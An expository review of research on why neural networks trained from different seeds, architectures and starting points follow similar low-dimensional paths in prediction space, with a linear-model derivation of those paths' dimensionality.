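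A random seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training images. When Fort and colleagues varied these separately, each increased the disagreement between networks' predictions, but the starting weights had the larger effect. Even with identical starting weights and batches, predictions differed slightly because arithmetic on graphics processors is not perfectly repeatable.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) measured this disagreement in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. They trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on the same CIFAR-10 pictures with different seeds and measured the share of test pictures on which the two predicted different labels. If each network has an error rate of ε, this share can range from zero, when they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, when they never err on the same picture. It was close to ε, with the test error between 1 and 1.3 times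 the disagreement, even when they used only 2,000 training pictures and the error rose above 50%. Two networks with 10% error would therefore disagree on about 8% to 10% of the pictures. Unlike Fort and colleagues, they found that changing only the order of the training pictures had nearly the same effect as changing only the starting weights.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match between disagreement and test error through calibration, which means that predicted probabilities agree with how often the predictions are right. Suppose that, for a group of pictures, 80% of networks trained with different random seeds predict cat and 20% predict dog. If the networks are well calibrated as a group, 80% of these pictures are cats and 20% are dogs. Two random networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and a single network mistakes a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat with the same probability.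 Jiang and colleagues proved that calibration leads to this equality on average, but they did not prove that networks must be calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022) showed in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises. In that case, the equality is least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when it would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

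### How both findings can be true

Part of the difference comes from the choice of images. Networks that fit the training set have to agree on it by the end of training, while Fort, Jiang and their colleagues looked at disagreement on new images. But Mao and colleagues also found narrow tubes on test images, so the choice of images can't explain all of the difference, and the rest comes from scale.

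Suppose two networks each misclassify 10% of the test pictures. They make the same mistake on 5% of the pictures, and each misclassifies another 5% that the other gets right. They disagree on 10% of the pictures, so their disagreement equals their error, the equality that Jiang and colleagues observed. On each picture where they disagree, one network assigns 90% probability to the correct class and 10% to one wrong class, while the other does the reverse. The distance on each of these pictures is 0.51. If their predictions are identical on all the other pictures, the average distance over all the pictures is 0.05.

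This distance is small compared with the 1.15 between ignorance and truth, so the two networks would look close together in a plot of all of training. But if they are certain of their correct answers on the pictures where they agree, and give the correct class a probability of 10% whenever they are wrong, each network is only about 0.12 from truth. The gap between them is then nearly half the distance that either still has to cover. Fort and colleagues make this comparison by dividing the disagreement by the error rate, while Mao and colleagues compare the gap with the full length of training, which makes it look small.

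Networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds also make different predictions. Mao and colleagues trained AllCNN with 30 seeds and averaged the networks' predicted probabilities in three ways. The ordinary mean had a test error of 25.0%, the geometric mean 20.9% and the harmonic mean 18.9%. If the networks had made identical predictions, all three averages would have been the same. The ordinary mean also lay visibly outside the points that the individual runs visited, so combining the predictions of several networks can produce a classifier unlike any of them.

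### Whether the optimiser changes the solution

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. It says the optimiser also affects the kind of network that training produces, much as the architecture does. This seems to conflict with the finding that the optimiser barely changes the path.

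In their main example, Pascanu and colleagues compare SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam, with an optimiser called Shampoo. Unlike Adam, Shampoo approximately accounts for how changing one weight alters the gradient for others. They expected this to reduce wasted movement and give the network a more compact internal representation of its inputs.

In one experiment, small networks trained in sequence on three versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the pixels rearranged differently in each version. All three optimisers started from the same weights, and the comparison covered ten seeds. Networks trained with Shampoo did best on the three tasks together, mainly because they forgot less of the earlier ones. Their internal signals also occupied fewer dimensions. In another test, a network trained on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it did well only on the last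 pair, and a lower learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a full study, and the networks and data are much smaller than those in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The results are still compatible with a shared path, because they concern internal representations and what happens when the training data change. Two networks can give the same probabilities on a fixed set of pictures while computing them differently, and they may then respond differently to further training. In another of the paper's examples, an optimiser that takes smaller steps for smaller weights tends to leave many weights near zero, and deleting them has little effect on performance. Comparing the networks' predictions would largely miss this difference between solutions.

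A more direct reason not to extend the CIFAR-10 result to all optimisers is that natural gradient descent, in its ideal form, follows the geodesic in prediction space, which is far from every trajectory that Mao and colleagues recorded. Shampoo belongs to the same broad family because it also corrects each step for curvature. SGD and Nesterov's acceleration make no such correction, and Adam treats each weight separately. Training the same six networks with Shampoo would show whether a practical method of this family moves towards the geodesic or stays close to the other runs.

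## Why the paths agree: learning order, starting point and data

Mao and colleagues suggest three reasons why such different networks follow nearby paths. The networks may learn the same easy images first, nearly all of them start close to ignorance, and natural images vary mostly along a few directions. Any of these could help explain why the training manifold is low-dimensional or why the runs stay close together within it, but the experiments support different explanations for the two.

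### Easy pictures first

If a network fits easy images before confusing ones, its training path must curve away from the geodesic, along which every image improves at the same rate. AllCNN stays closest to the geodesic and the large ResNet goes farthest. If uneven learning causes the curve, the large ResNet learns less evenly across images than AllCNN does.

Learning easy pictures first brings runs together only if the same pictures are easy for all of them. The imaginary runs that learned one picture at a time in random orders were 0.58 apart halfway through. If they had all followed the same order, the distance would have been zero, although each run would have been just as far from the geodesic. Two such runs would be 0.15 apart, the typical distance between configurations, if they differed on 13% of the pictures.

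Mao and colleagues did not report the order in which their networks learned individual images, but cited earlier work on it. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random starts and counted how many classified each image correctly at each stage of training.

After a few epochs, most images were classified correctly by nearly all of the 27 networks or by nearly none. As training went on, images moved from the second group to the first without spending long in between. If the networks had learned independently, then at 50% accuracy most images would be classified correctly by 11 to 16 networks, and the chance that all 27 got a given image right would be about one in 134 million. The networks rarely misclassified an image once they had learned it, so each image has a fairly definite place in the learning order. When the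 networks were wrong, they also mostly agreed on the label.

To compare architectures, Hacohen and colleagues gave each image an accessibility score, which is the share of networks that classify it correctly, averaged over the epochs. An image that the networks learn early has a high score. They then correlated the scores from different groups of networks on the ImageNet training images:

| Groups compared | Correlation of accessibility scores |
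|---|---|
| 13 ResNet-50s and 13 other ResNet-50s | 0.99 |
| 27 ResNet-50s and 6 DenseNets | 0.97 |
| 27 ResNet-50s and 22 AlexNets | 0.87 |

AlexNet is an older convolutional network with an error rate of 45%, compared with 24% for ResNet-50, so the last correlation is high for two networks of such different quality. At equal accuracy, the two architectures classified mostly the same images correctly. After the AlexNets stopped improving, the ResNets first learned the remaining images that AlexNet could classify, then images that it could not. These correlations probably overstate how well two individual networks agree, because averaging over a group removes much of the randomness of single runs.

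The order in which networks learned images also changed little with the optimiser, learning rate, batch size or depth. Networks trained on separate random portions of a training set learned a common set of test images in almost the same order, so the order depends little on which examples a network sees. Even a convolutional network without its nonlinear parts first learned roughly the same images as the full version, although it reached only 43% accuracy, compared with 56% for the full version.

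These results also help show whether networks agree on individual pictures or only on which classes are easy, which the CIFAR-10 distances leave open. Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs. If the networks had agreed only on which class was easier, about the same share of them would have classified each cat correctly, and likewise for each dog. At 75% accuracy, for example, those two shares could not both be close to 0 or 1. But throughout training, most pictures were classified correctly by nearly all the networks or by almost none, so the networks must have agreed on particular cats and dogs. Shuffling the CIFAR-10 pictures within each class would therefore probably move the trajectories apart, though only the experiment could show how far.

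### Where the order breaks down

A common order does not follow from gradient descent alone. Hacohen and colleagues found three cases in which networks learned the training data without one:

- They trained 100 networks on artificial striped patterns (Gabor patches) in 12 overlapping classes that differed in angle and colour. The networks ended with similar accuracy but seemed to learn the patterns in different orders.
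- They trained fully connected networks to separate points from two largely overlapping Gaussian distributions. The results looked the same as for networks that learn independently.
- They gave photographs of small mammals random labels. The networks eventually fit every training label, but each learned them in its own order.

The data alone do not produce a common learning order either. Hacohen and colleagues trained AdaBoost on CIFAR-10. This older method combines many simple classifiers, adding them one at a time, so its accuracy also rises in steps. Its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of the neural networks. When they replaced the raw pixels with the internal features of a network trained on ImageNet, AdaBoost's accuracy rose sharply but the correlation fell to 0.05. AdaBoost is much less accurate than a neural network on raw pixels, but this does not seem to explain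 the low correlation.

The common order appears when neural networks learn natural data with meaningful labels. Hacohen and colleagues do not explain what makes an example easy, but they did find that difficulty depends on the data set, since the same picture could be easy in one and hard in another.

### New pictures that nearly every network gets right or wrong

Networks can also agree on new images because few of those images are of intermediate difficulty. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 13 networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They started from a ResNet-18 and changed one thing at a time, such as the optimiser, the learning rate, the order of the data or the architecture. All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the images and all were wrong on 14.3%. If the images were equally difficult and the networks made errors independently,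 networks with the same average accuracy as these (69%) would all be right on less than 1% of the images.

They measured agreement between two networks by error consistency, which compares how often both are right or both are wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Two networks with 69% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on about 57% of images by chance. The measured consistency was about 0.7, so they agreed in this way on about 87%. Changing the architecture lowered the consistency no more than leaving the graphics processor's small random errors uncontrolled did.

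Meding and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 much more varied models, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and text. On 46.0% of the images, at least ten models were right, and on another 11.5%, at least ten were wrong. Incorrect labels explained only a small part of this pattern.

When they removed the images that nearly all models got right or nearly all got wrong, error consistency fell sharply, in many cases to around zero. They conclude that these images hide real differences between models. They also argue that the drop is not automatic, because any two models could still agree on the remaining images. That is true, but selecting images this way does lower error consistency. With only two models, removing every image that both get right or both get wrong would leave only disagreements. The effect is weaker with 11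 or 13 models, so the true consistency on images of middling difficulty is probably low but somewhat above the reported values.

The Bhattacharyya distance is also an average over pictures, so two trajectories can be close on average while the networks differ considerably on the pictures that distinguish them. Suppose two networks make identical predictions on 57.5% of the test pictures, the share that Meding and colleagues call trivial or impossible. If their average distance over all the pictures is 0.15, their average distance on the rest is about 0.35.

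People can see some of what makes an image hard for networks. Meding and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of images, one the networks always got right and one they always got wrong, and asked which was easier for a network. The volunteers chose correctly 81% of the time. In a follow-up, networks averaged 61% accuracy on images that showed objects in a normal way and 34% on images that showed them in a very odd way. Images with several kinds of object also tended to be harder. None of these features fully explained the difficulty.

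### Starting from the wrong labels

Nearly all the CIFAR-10 runs start close to ignorance, so their early agreement could come from the starting point alone. Mao and colleagues tested this by starting some networks elsewhere. They randomly labeled all the CIFAR-10 training pictures three times, and each labeling defines a corner of prediction space far from truth. They trained AllCNN networks to fit these labels, using plain SGD without augmentation or weight decay. Then they trained the resulting networks, with ten different sets of weights, on the correct labels.

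The runs towards the random labels were already low-dimensional, on both training and test pictures. Mao and colleagues conclude that a low dimension does not require labels with a learnable pattern. Together with the small-mammal experiment, this suggests that a low dimension does not require a common learning order either, since networks that memorise random labels seem to have none. However, the two experiments used different pictures and networks, and Mao and colleagues do not report the explained stress for the random-label stage alone or how close its runs were to one another. Runs that share a start and a target should be low-dimensional even if each fits the pictures in its own order.

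The second stage is more informative about the path. The direct route, or geodesic, from a random-label corner to truth does not pass near ignorance. A random label is correct for about one picture in ten, and for these the geodesic stays at the correct label, 1.15 from ignorance. For the others, it moves probability from the wrong class to the right one and is closest to ignorance when each has 50%, at a distance of (ln 5)/2, or 0.80. The average over all pictures is 0.84 (Mao and colleagues print 0.83), which is the closest a network on this geodesic comes to ignorance.

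The real runs came much closer to ignorance, with a smallest distance between 0.1 and 0.5 depending on the weights. For comparison, a network that spread its probability evenly over eight of the ten classes on every picture would be 0.11 from ignorance, and one that spread it evenly over four would be 0.46 away. Some networks therefore lost nearly all of their wrong confidence, while others kept a fair amount. One plausible reason for the detour is that the cross-entropy loss is very high for confident mistakes, so becoming less certain everywhere lowers it quickly.

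The networks joined the ordinary path at different points and by separate routes, without first forgetting all the wrong labels and starting again. By a progress of 0.27 ± 0.15, which usually took no more than three epochs, most were within 0.15 of networks that had started near ignorance. Two ordinary configurations are typically about 0.15 apart, so by this measure the networks had become hard to distinguish from normal runs.

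The distances are better evidence of a shared path than the explained stress of the same experiment, which was over 87% with three coordinates. Ignorance, truth and three corners are only five points, and five points never need more than four coordinates, so the explained stress could be high even if the runs took separate routes. The distances show that the runs came together long before fitting the labels required them to agree. The main weakness is that all the runs used one architecture and one training recipe.

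The starting point had a lasting effect on predictions for the test pictures. The networks that had first learned random labels came close to the normal runs partway through training, but then moved away again and ended with higher test error. Two networks can therefore follow nearly the same path on the training pictures and still make different predictions on new ones.

### Data with and without a few dominant directions

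In natural images, a few pixel patterns, such as overall brightness, account for most of the variation, and the eigenvalues of the remaining patterns fall over many powers of ten. Data with this structure are called sloppy. To test whether sloppiness makes the training paths low-dimensional, Mao and colleagues made artificial data whose sloppiness they could control.

Each example was a list of 200 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, with 5,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing. The variance in direction $i$ was

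$$\lambda_i = 50\,c\,e^{-ci}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, each direction has 61% of the variance of the previous direction, so the first ten directions contain over 99% of the total variance. With $c = 0.001$, the last of the 200 directions still has 82% of the variance of the first, so the data are almost isotropic (spread equally in every direction).

Mao and colleagues used a small network with random weights, called the teacher, to assign each example to one of five classes. They then trained other networks, the students, to reproduce these labels. The 160 student runs combined one or two hidden layers, SGD with or without Nesterov's acceleration, two batch sizes, weight decay or none, and ten seeds.

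Students that started near ignorance had low-dimensional trajectories on both kinds of data. The explained stress of ten coordinates is 87% in the main text and 99% in the appendix, and the article does not explain the difference. Either figure is high enough to show that trajectories can be low-dimensional without sloppy inputs. If anything, explained stress was slightly lower for the sloppy data. Mao and colleagues speculate that sloppy data are harder to optimise on, which gives details such as the learning rate more influence. Much of the extra spread was near truth and came from runs with Nesterov's acceleration.

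The kind of data did affect how closely the runs agreed. On the isotropic data, different training configurations followed more distinct paths, so the choice of architecture mattered more.

Mao and colleagues then changed the starting points. They gave students with one hidden layer much larger random weights than usual, so the students began near corners of prediction space, with nearly all their probability on one class for each example. The researchers picked ten such corners and trained 200 networks from each. When they compared different numbers of corners, they kept the total at 200 runs, for example 100 from each of two corners or 40 from each of five.

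Explained stress was still high, at 85% with ten coordinates, for runs from all ten corners. The drop due to the separate starts is negligible if the earlier figure of 87% is right, but considerable if 99% is. The comparison is imperfect either way, because the runs near ignorance also included networks with two hidden layers. The ten corners and truth are eleven points, which need at most ten coordinates, so 85% would not be surprising even if the runs had met only at the end.

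On the sloppy data, runs from different corners quickly came together and then approached truth along the same route, much as the AllCNNs did on CIFAR-10. Runs on the isotropic data stayed more clearly apart, and the first three coordinates captured less of the stress. Because the two conditions differ mainly in the spread of the inputs, this is the most direct evidence that sloppy data pull trajectories together. However, it comes from plots and explained stress for one small architecture, and Mao and colleagues did not report distances between these trajectories.

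### Which causes are sufficient or necessary

Each of these experiments removed something that could have been responsible for the shared path:

| What the experiment removed | Still low-dimensional? | Did the runs still follow a common path? |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable labels (random labels on CIFAR-10) | Yes | Not measured; separate networks showed no common learning order |
| A common start (CIFAR-10 from random-label corners) | Yes, over 87% with three coordinates | Mostly, from a progress of about 0.27 |
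| Sloppy inputs (isotropic data, from near ignorance) | Yes, 87% or 99% with ten coordinates | Less than on sloppy data |
| A common start and sloppy inputs (isotropic data, from ten corners) | Yes, 85% with ten coordinates | Runs from different corners stayed more separate |

None of the three proposed causes is necessary for a low dimension, as measured by explained stress. A common start and a common target are enough together, because even imaginary runs that learn the pictures in random orders reach 97% explained stress with three coordinates. Starting near ignorance helps mainly because the runs then have fewer different starting points.

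A shared learning order is enough for a common path almost by definition, because two networks that have learned the same pictures to the same degree at every stage are close together in prediction space. The order makes the finding easier to understand by showing which predictions the networks agree on, but it does not explain why the same pictures are easy for both a ResNet and an AlexNet. It is also an incomplete explanation because distances depend on the probabilities of wrong classes too.

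Sloppy data are the best candidate for a deeper cause of the agreement. Runs from distant starting points quickly came together on CIFAR-10 and on the sloppy artificial data, but less so on isotropic data. So when the data are sloppy, runs do not need a common start to follow a common path on the training examples. These results do not show that sloppy data are sufficient in general, because the labels may matter too. The random-label experiment used the same sloppy pictures, but Mao and colleagues did not measure how close its runs were.

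The experiments also never removed all the structure at once. Random labels were paired with natural images, and isotropic inputs with labels from a simple teacher network. Training on isotropic inputs with random labels, starting from many different corners, would show whether a shared target alone is enough to keep real networks in a few dimensions. In their later work on linear models, Mao and colleagues attribute the low dimension to the task rather than to any limit on what networks can represent. They treat the spread of the inputs and the size of the starting weights as separate influences.

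## A derivation for linear models

A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs. The model is simple enough that one can calculate how the data, the starting weights and the length of training shape the trajectories, whereas the experiments could only measure these effects. *Analytical characterization of sloppiness in neural networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2026) does this calculation. It is the published version of the 2025 paper that added linear networks to the CIFAR-10 embedding.

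Linear classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 move through a similar set to deep networks, and InPCA coordinates computed from the linear classifiers alone also represent the deep networks well. Linear classifiers have no hidden layers, so the shape of the set probably does not depend on depth. Some of the resemblance is expected, however, because both kinds of model start near ignorance and move towards truth.

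Mao's thesis chapter on this work gives another reason. The experiments suggested that sloppy data and a start near ignorance both matter. Sloppy data might make the Fisher information matrix sloppy too, and if that matrix changes little during training, it would indicate how wide the training manifold is in each direction. In a linear model, the Fisher matrix is the correlation matrix of the data and never changes, so the idea can be worked out exactly.

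### How the error shrinks

Put the $n$ training inputs in a table $X$, one row per example, and their targets in a list $y$. After $t$ steps, a model with weights $w_t$ has errors, or residuals, $r_t = Xw_t - y$. The loss is half the average squared residual, and its gradient is $X^\top r_t/n$. A step of size $a$ therefore changes the weights by $-aX^\top r_t/n$. Multiplying this by $X$ gives the change in the predictions, so

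$$r_{t+1} = (I - aK)\,r_t, \qquad K = \frac{1}{n}XX^\top.$$

Each entry of $K$ is the inner product of two inputs divided by $n$, and measures how similar the two examples are. The equation no longer contains the weights, so the path in prediction space depends only on $K$, the step size and the initial residuals.

Each eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors across the examples, and gradient descent shrinks it without mixing it with the others. If its eigenvalue is $\lambda$, every step multiplies that part of the error by $1 - a\lambda$. For eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and a step size of 0.5, this gives:

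| Eigenvalue | Factor per step | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Steps to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | about 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 138 |

After 10 steps, the model has almost finished learning one pattern, is partway through another and has barely begun the last. The order is the same for every starting point and every set of targets, because these determine only the initial error in each pattern. Each example is a mixture of patterns, and the model learns it early if most of its error is in the patterns that the model learns quickly.

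The gap between two runs follows the same equation, because it is the difference between their residuals, which shrink by the same factors. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the gap shrinks at the same rate as the remaining error, and the runs meet only at the end. Runs can meet earlier if the eigenvalues are unequal. Suppose two runs differ only in the fastest pattern of the table, while most of their error is in the slowest. After 10 steps, the gap has shrunk by 99.9% but the error by only 5%. This plausibly explains why networks from distant starting points came together quickly on sloppy data and stayed apart on isotropic data.

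### Where the spread comes from

To count dimensions, Mao and colleagues imagine training the same linear model from infinitely many random starts and applying ordinary PCA to the residuals at every step. They make three main assumptions:

- The eigenvalues of $K$ fall geometrically from 1, as $\lambda_i = e^{-c(i-1)}$. A larger slope $c$ means sloppier data.
- The initial weights are random with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and the targets come from a true set of weights with variance $\sigma_*^2$. There are more weights than examples, so the model can fit every target.
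- The step size is below 1, so every part of the error shrinks steadily.

For $T$ recorded steps, the covariance matrix of the residuals is

$$P(T) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-aK)^t\,yy^\top(I-aK)^t}_{\text{targets}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-aK)^{2t}K}_{\text{initial weights}} - \underbrace{\bar r\,\bar r^\top}_{\text{mean}}.$$

The target term describes the path a run would take from zero weights. All runs share this path, so the term has few dimensions unless the path bends in many directions. The initial-weight term describes how the runs scatter around this path.

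The last term appears because PCA subtracts the average residual, $\bar r$. The term is the outer product of this vector with itself, so it has rank one and can lower the effective number of dimensions by at most one. When training runs well beyond $1/(a\lambda_n)$ steps, where $\lambda_n$ is the smallest eigenvalue, this term shrinks as $1/T^2$ while the other two shrink as $1/T$, so it eventually becomes negligible. With 50 examples, a slope of 0.2 and a step size close to 1, $1/(a\lambda_n)$ is about 18,000 steps.

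The three-eigenvalue example shows how differently the targets and the initial weights behave. Give both sets of weights a variance of 1, and suppose the targets have a typical amount of each pattern, which is the square root of its eigenvalue. These are the eigenvalues of each term, added up over the steps:

| Term | Steps recorded | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
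| Initial weights | 10 | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Initial weights | 100 | 1.33 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| Targets | 1 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Targets | 10 | 1.74 | 0.35 | under 0.01 |
| Targets | 100 | 2.00 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

The two terms have the same total at each stage, but more of the target term's total lies in the leading direction. This is because the target error is the same in every run and its parts shrink together in a fixed relation, while the random starts give each pattern an independent error.

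Longer training also spreads the initial-weight term more evenly. A slow pattern starts with little scatter but keeps it for longer, and the two effects nearly cancel. The exact eigenvalue, again added up over the steps, is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{a}\cdot\frac{1-(1-a\lambda_i)^{2T}}{2-a\lambda_i}.$$

For every pattern the model has finished learning, this is between $\sigma_w^2/2a$ and $\sigma_w^2/a$. For patterns the model has barely begun to learn, this is roughly $\sigma_w^2 T\lambda_i$, which falls as fast as the data's eigenvalues. The nearly flat stretch includes about $\ln(2aT)/c$ directions. With a slope of 0.2 and a step size close to 1, that is 23 directions after 50 steps and 46 after 5,000.

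### The three lemmas

The three lemmas turn this picture into bounds. One limits how many dimensions the common path can have. If $\lambda_i^{y}$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue of the target term, then

$$\frac{\lambda_{1+2i}^{y}}{\lambda_1^{y}} < 4\rho^{-2i}, \qquad \rho = \exp\left(\frac{\pi^2}{2\ln(8\lambda_1/\lambda_n - 4)}\right).$$

The proof uses a result from control theory, where engineers replace a large system with a small one that behaves nearly the same way. The target term has the same form as a matrix they use to find which states an input can reach, and the eigenvalues of such matrices fall quickly when the input has low rank.

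With 50 examples and a slope of 0.2, the largest eigenvalue of $K$ is about 18,000 times the smallest. This makes ρ about 1.51 and the bound $4 \times 0.436^i$. The bound on the third eigenvalue is 1.74 times the largest eigenvalue, so it is no constraint. The bound falls to 76% of the largest eigenvalue for the fifth, 6% for the eleventh and 0.1% for the twenty-first. Mao and colleagues found that the actual eigenvalues typically fall about twice as fast, so the bound is rather loose.

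This bound allows the path more dimensions when the data are sloppier. If all the eigenvalues are equal, every part of the error shrinks at the same rate and the path is a straight line. Unequal eigenvalues make the path bend each time the model has fitted one pattern and slower ones remain. This may help account for the slightly lower explained stress for the sloppy artificial data in the 2024 experiments, which Mao and colleagues attributed to harder optimisation.

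Another lemma bounds the size of the leading direction:

$$\lVert y\rVert^2 \le \lambda_1^{y} \le \lVert y\rVert^2\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-a\lambda_n)^{2t}, \qquad \lVert y\rVert^2 \approx \sigma_*^2\sum_i \lambda_i.$$

The lower bound holds because the starting point alone contributes $\lVert y\rVert^2$. Therefore, when the true weights are much larger than the initial ones, the leading direction of the targets is much larger than any direction of the initial-weight term.

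The remaining lemma combines the two terms. With $k^* = \min\{\ln(2aT)/2c,\; n/2\}$, the eigenvalues of their sum satisfy

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1} \le \begin{cases}\min\left\{1,\; 4\rho^{-(i-1)} + \dfrac{\sigma_w^2}{a\lVert y\rVert^2}\right\} & i \le 2k^*,\\[2ex] 4\rho^{-(k^*-1)} + \dfrac{\sigma_w^2}{a\lVert y\rVert^2}\min\{1,\; 2aT\lambda_{i-k^*+1}\} & i > 2k^*.\end{cases}$$

The targets determine how fast the leading eigenvalues fall, until the eigenvalues reach a floor that depends on the initial weights. Beyond about $2k^*$ directions, training has not yet reached the remaining patterns, and the contribution of the initial weights falls again.

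Mao and colleagues confirmed this division numerically, using 50 examples, 50 steps, a slope of 0.2, an initial-weight variance of 0.1 and a true-weight variance of 2. The targets closely matched the leading eigenvalues of the sum, and the initial weights matched the later ones. With a step size close to 1, the floor here is about 0.9% of the largest eigenvalue.

The lemma is less precise about the later directions. In the same example, its bound is about 1% at the 22nd direction and then jumps to about 6%, because one of its terms stops falling. The true eigenvalues are sorted in decreasing order, so the bound of about 1% still holds for the later directions. The formula gives the general shape of the spectrum, but it is too loose in the tail to count dimensions.

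### The phase diagram

To count the dimensions, Mao and colleagues calculated how many principal components are needed to explain 95% of the variance. They varied the slope from 0.01 to 0.41, the training time from about 60 to 100,000 steps, and the ratio $\sigma_*/\sigma_w$ of true to initial weights. With 50 examples, the smallest eigenvalue is 61% of the largest at a slope of 0.01 and about two billionths of the largest at a slope of 0.41.

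When the true weights are 4.38 times the initial ones, a few dimensions are enough for most slopes and training times. More are needed in a band along which the logarithm of the training time rises in proportion to the slope. When the ratio is above about 9, fewer than three dimensions are enough across a continuous region of the diagram.

At ratios of 1.32 and 0.33, the scatter from the initial weights matters much more. Data with a shallow slope then produce many dimensions no matter how long training lasts, because the random starts differ in nearly every pattern. Data with a steep slope still produce few dimensions when training is short, but the models have not fitted the data yet. The number of dimensions rises as training continues and the models learn slower patterns.

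The ratio corresponds roughly to how far from ignorance a network starts. When a network starts near ignorance, the labels account for most of its initial error. The linear calculation therefore supports the idea that starting near ignorance helps keep trajectories low-dimensional. It also shows that sloppy data are not strictly necessary for this, because with small initial weights and equal eigenvalues, every run follows almost the same straight line.

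The CIFAR-10 networks are harder to place in the diagram. Mao and colleagues put most of them among short runs on data with a steep spectrum, where the models are alike partly because they have learned only the fast patterns. In the thesis, Mao instead puts them among long runs on data with a shallow spectrum. Neither region is an obvious match, because most of the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly and natural images have a steep spectrum.

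The two papers also differ on whether training is low-dimensional for networks that start far from ignorance. In the linear paper, Mao and colleagues cite the random-label and synthetic experiments as evidence that it is not. In the 2024 article, Mao and colleagues had called the synthetic runs "still effectively low-dimensional", with 85% explained stress in ten coordinates.

The papers may disagree partly because they use different standards. Explained stress gives little weight to small eigenvalues, while the 95% criterion counts them in full, so ten coordinates could score well on explained stress and still miss the 95% criterion. Adding separate starting points lowered explained stress in the leading coordinates, which agrees with the linear calculation. But the scores in the 2024 article do not justify calling those runs high-dimensional.

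Mao and colleagues also suggest using the diagram to estimate the smallest model that could fit a given data set within a given training time. Their calculation does not show that this would work, because they count the dimensions of the trajectories only for models with enough weights to fit every example and do not examine smaller models that might fail.

### Noise, weight decay and different kernels

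The random batches of stochastic gradient descent add noise to the weights. Mao and colleagues model this noise as random kicks whose directions follow the spread of the inputs. For a batch of size $b$, they replace the floor in the combined lemma with

$$\frac{1}{\lVert y\rVert^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{a} + \frac{a}{b}\right).$$

If the step size and batch size rise by the same factor, the noise term $a/b$ stays the same. This fits the small differences between the CIFAR-10 runs, which changed the two settings roughly in proportion. But doubling both settings halves the initial-weight term, so one would have to double the variance of the initial weights to keep the dimension unchanged.

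The formula adds the noise as a fixed amount. If the kicks kept the same strength, their contribution would grow with every recorded step, and long training would have many more dimensions than the formula allows. But constant kicks describe the end of training poorly, because real batch noise weakens as a model fits its data. With squared error, each example's gradient is proportional to its residual, so a model that fits every example has no noise left.

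For weight decay of strength γ, Mao and colleagues add γ to every eigenvalue of $K$, so the slow patterns speed up the most. Their equation then brings the residuals all the way to zero. Working through the gradient step gives an additional constant term:

$$r_{t+1} = \big(I - a(K+\gamma I)\big)r_t - a\gamma y.$$

This term stops the predictions short of the targets. It agrees with the experiments, in which networks with weight decay ended at lower progress.

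The derivation also extends to kernel machines, which makes it more useful for comparing architectures. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel machine bases its predictions on these similarities. Its residuals follow the same equation, with $K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j)/n$ for a kernel $k$, so the same bounds apply even though the predictions are no longer linear in the inputs. Some kernels, such as a very local Gaussian, have quickly falling eigenvalues even when the input covariance does not. Isotropic inputs can therefore still produce a sloppy $K$, which is another possible reason why isotropic data did not raise the dimension in the experiments.

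Treating each architecture as a different kernel gives a bound for a mixture of architectures. For $M$ kernels, the leading eigenvalues satisfy

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1} \le \min\left\{1,\; \frac{4}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\rho_m^{-\lfloor (i-1)/M\rfloor} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{a\lVert y\rVert^2}\right\}.$$

The brackets in the exponent mean rounding down to a whole number. If the kernels have similar spectra, the eigenvalues may fall $M$ times more slowly, since each kernel could add different directions to the path. With 50 examples, a slope of 0.2 and very small initial weights, the bound for one kernel falls below 5% at the 12th direction. For six kernels, it would not fall below 5% until the 67th direction, but 50 examples allow only 50 directions. The bound therefore does not guarantee a low dimension for six unrelated architectures on so few examples.

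Mao and colleagues infer that the CIFAR-10 result can arise only if the "effective kernels" of all the networks have quickly falling eigenvalues. This is too strong, because their own calculation allows a low dimension with equal eigenvalues when the initial weights are small. Quickly falling eigenvalues also wouldn't make different architectures follow the same path, because two kernels can have identical eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, and the models would then learn different patterns first. For a ResNet and a transformer to follow nearby paths, their kernels have to group examples in similar ways.

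### From linear models to deep networks

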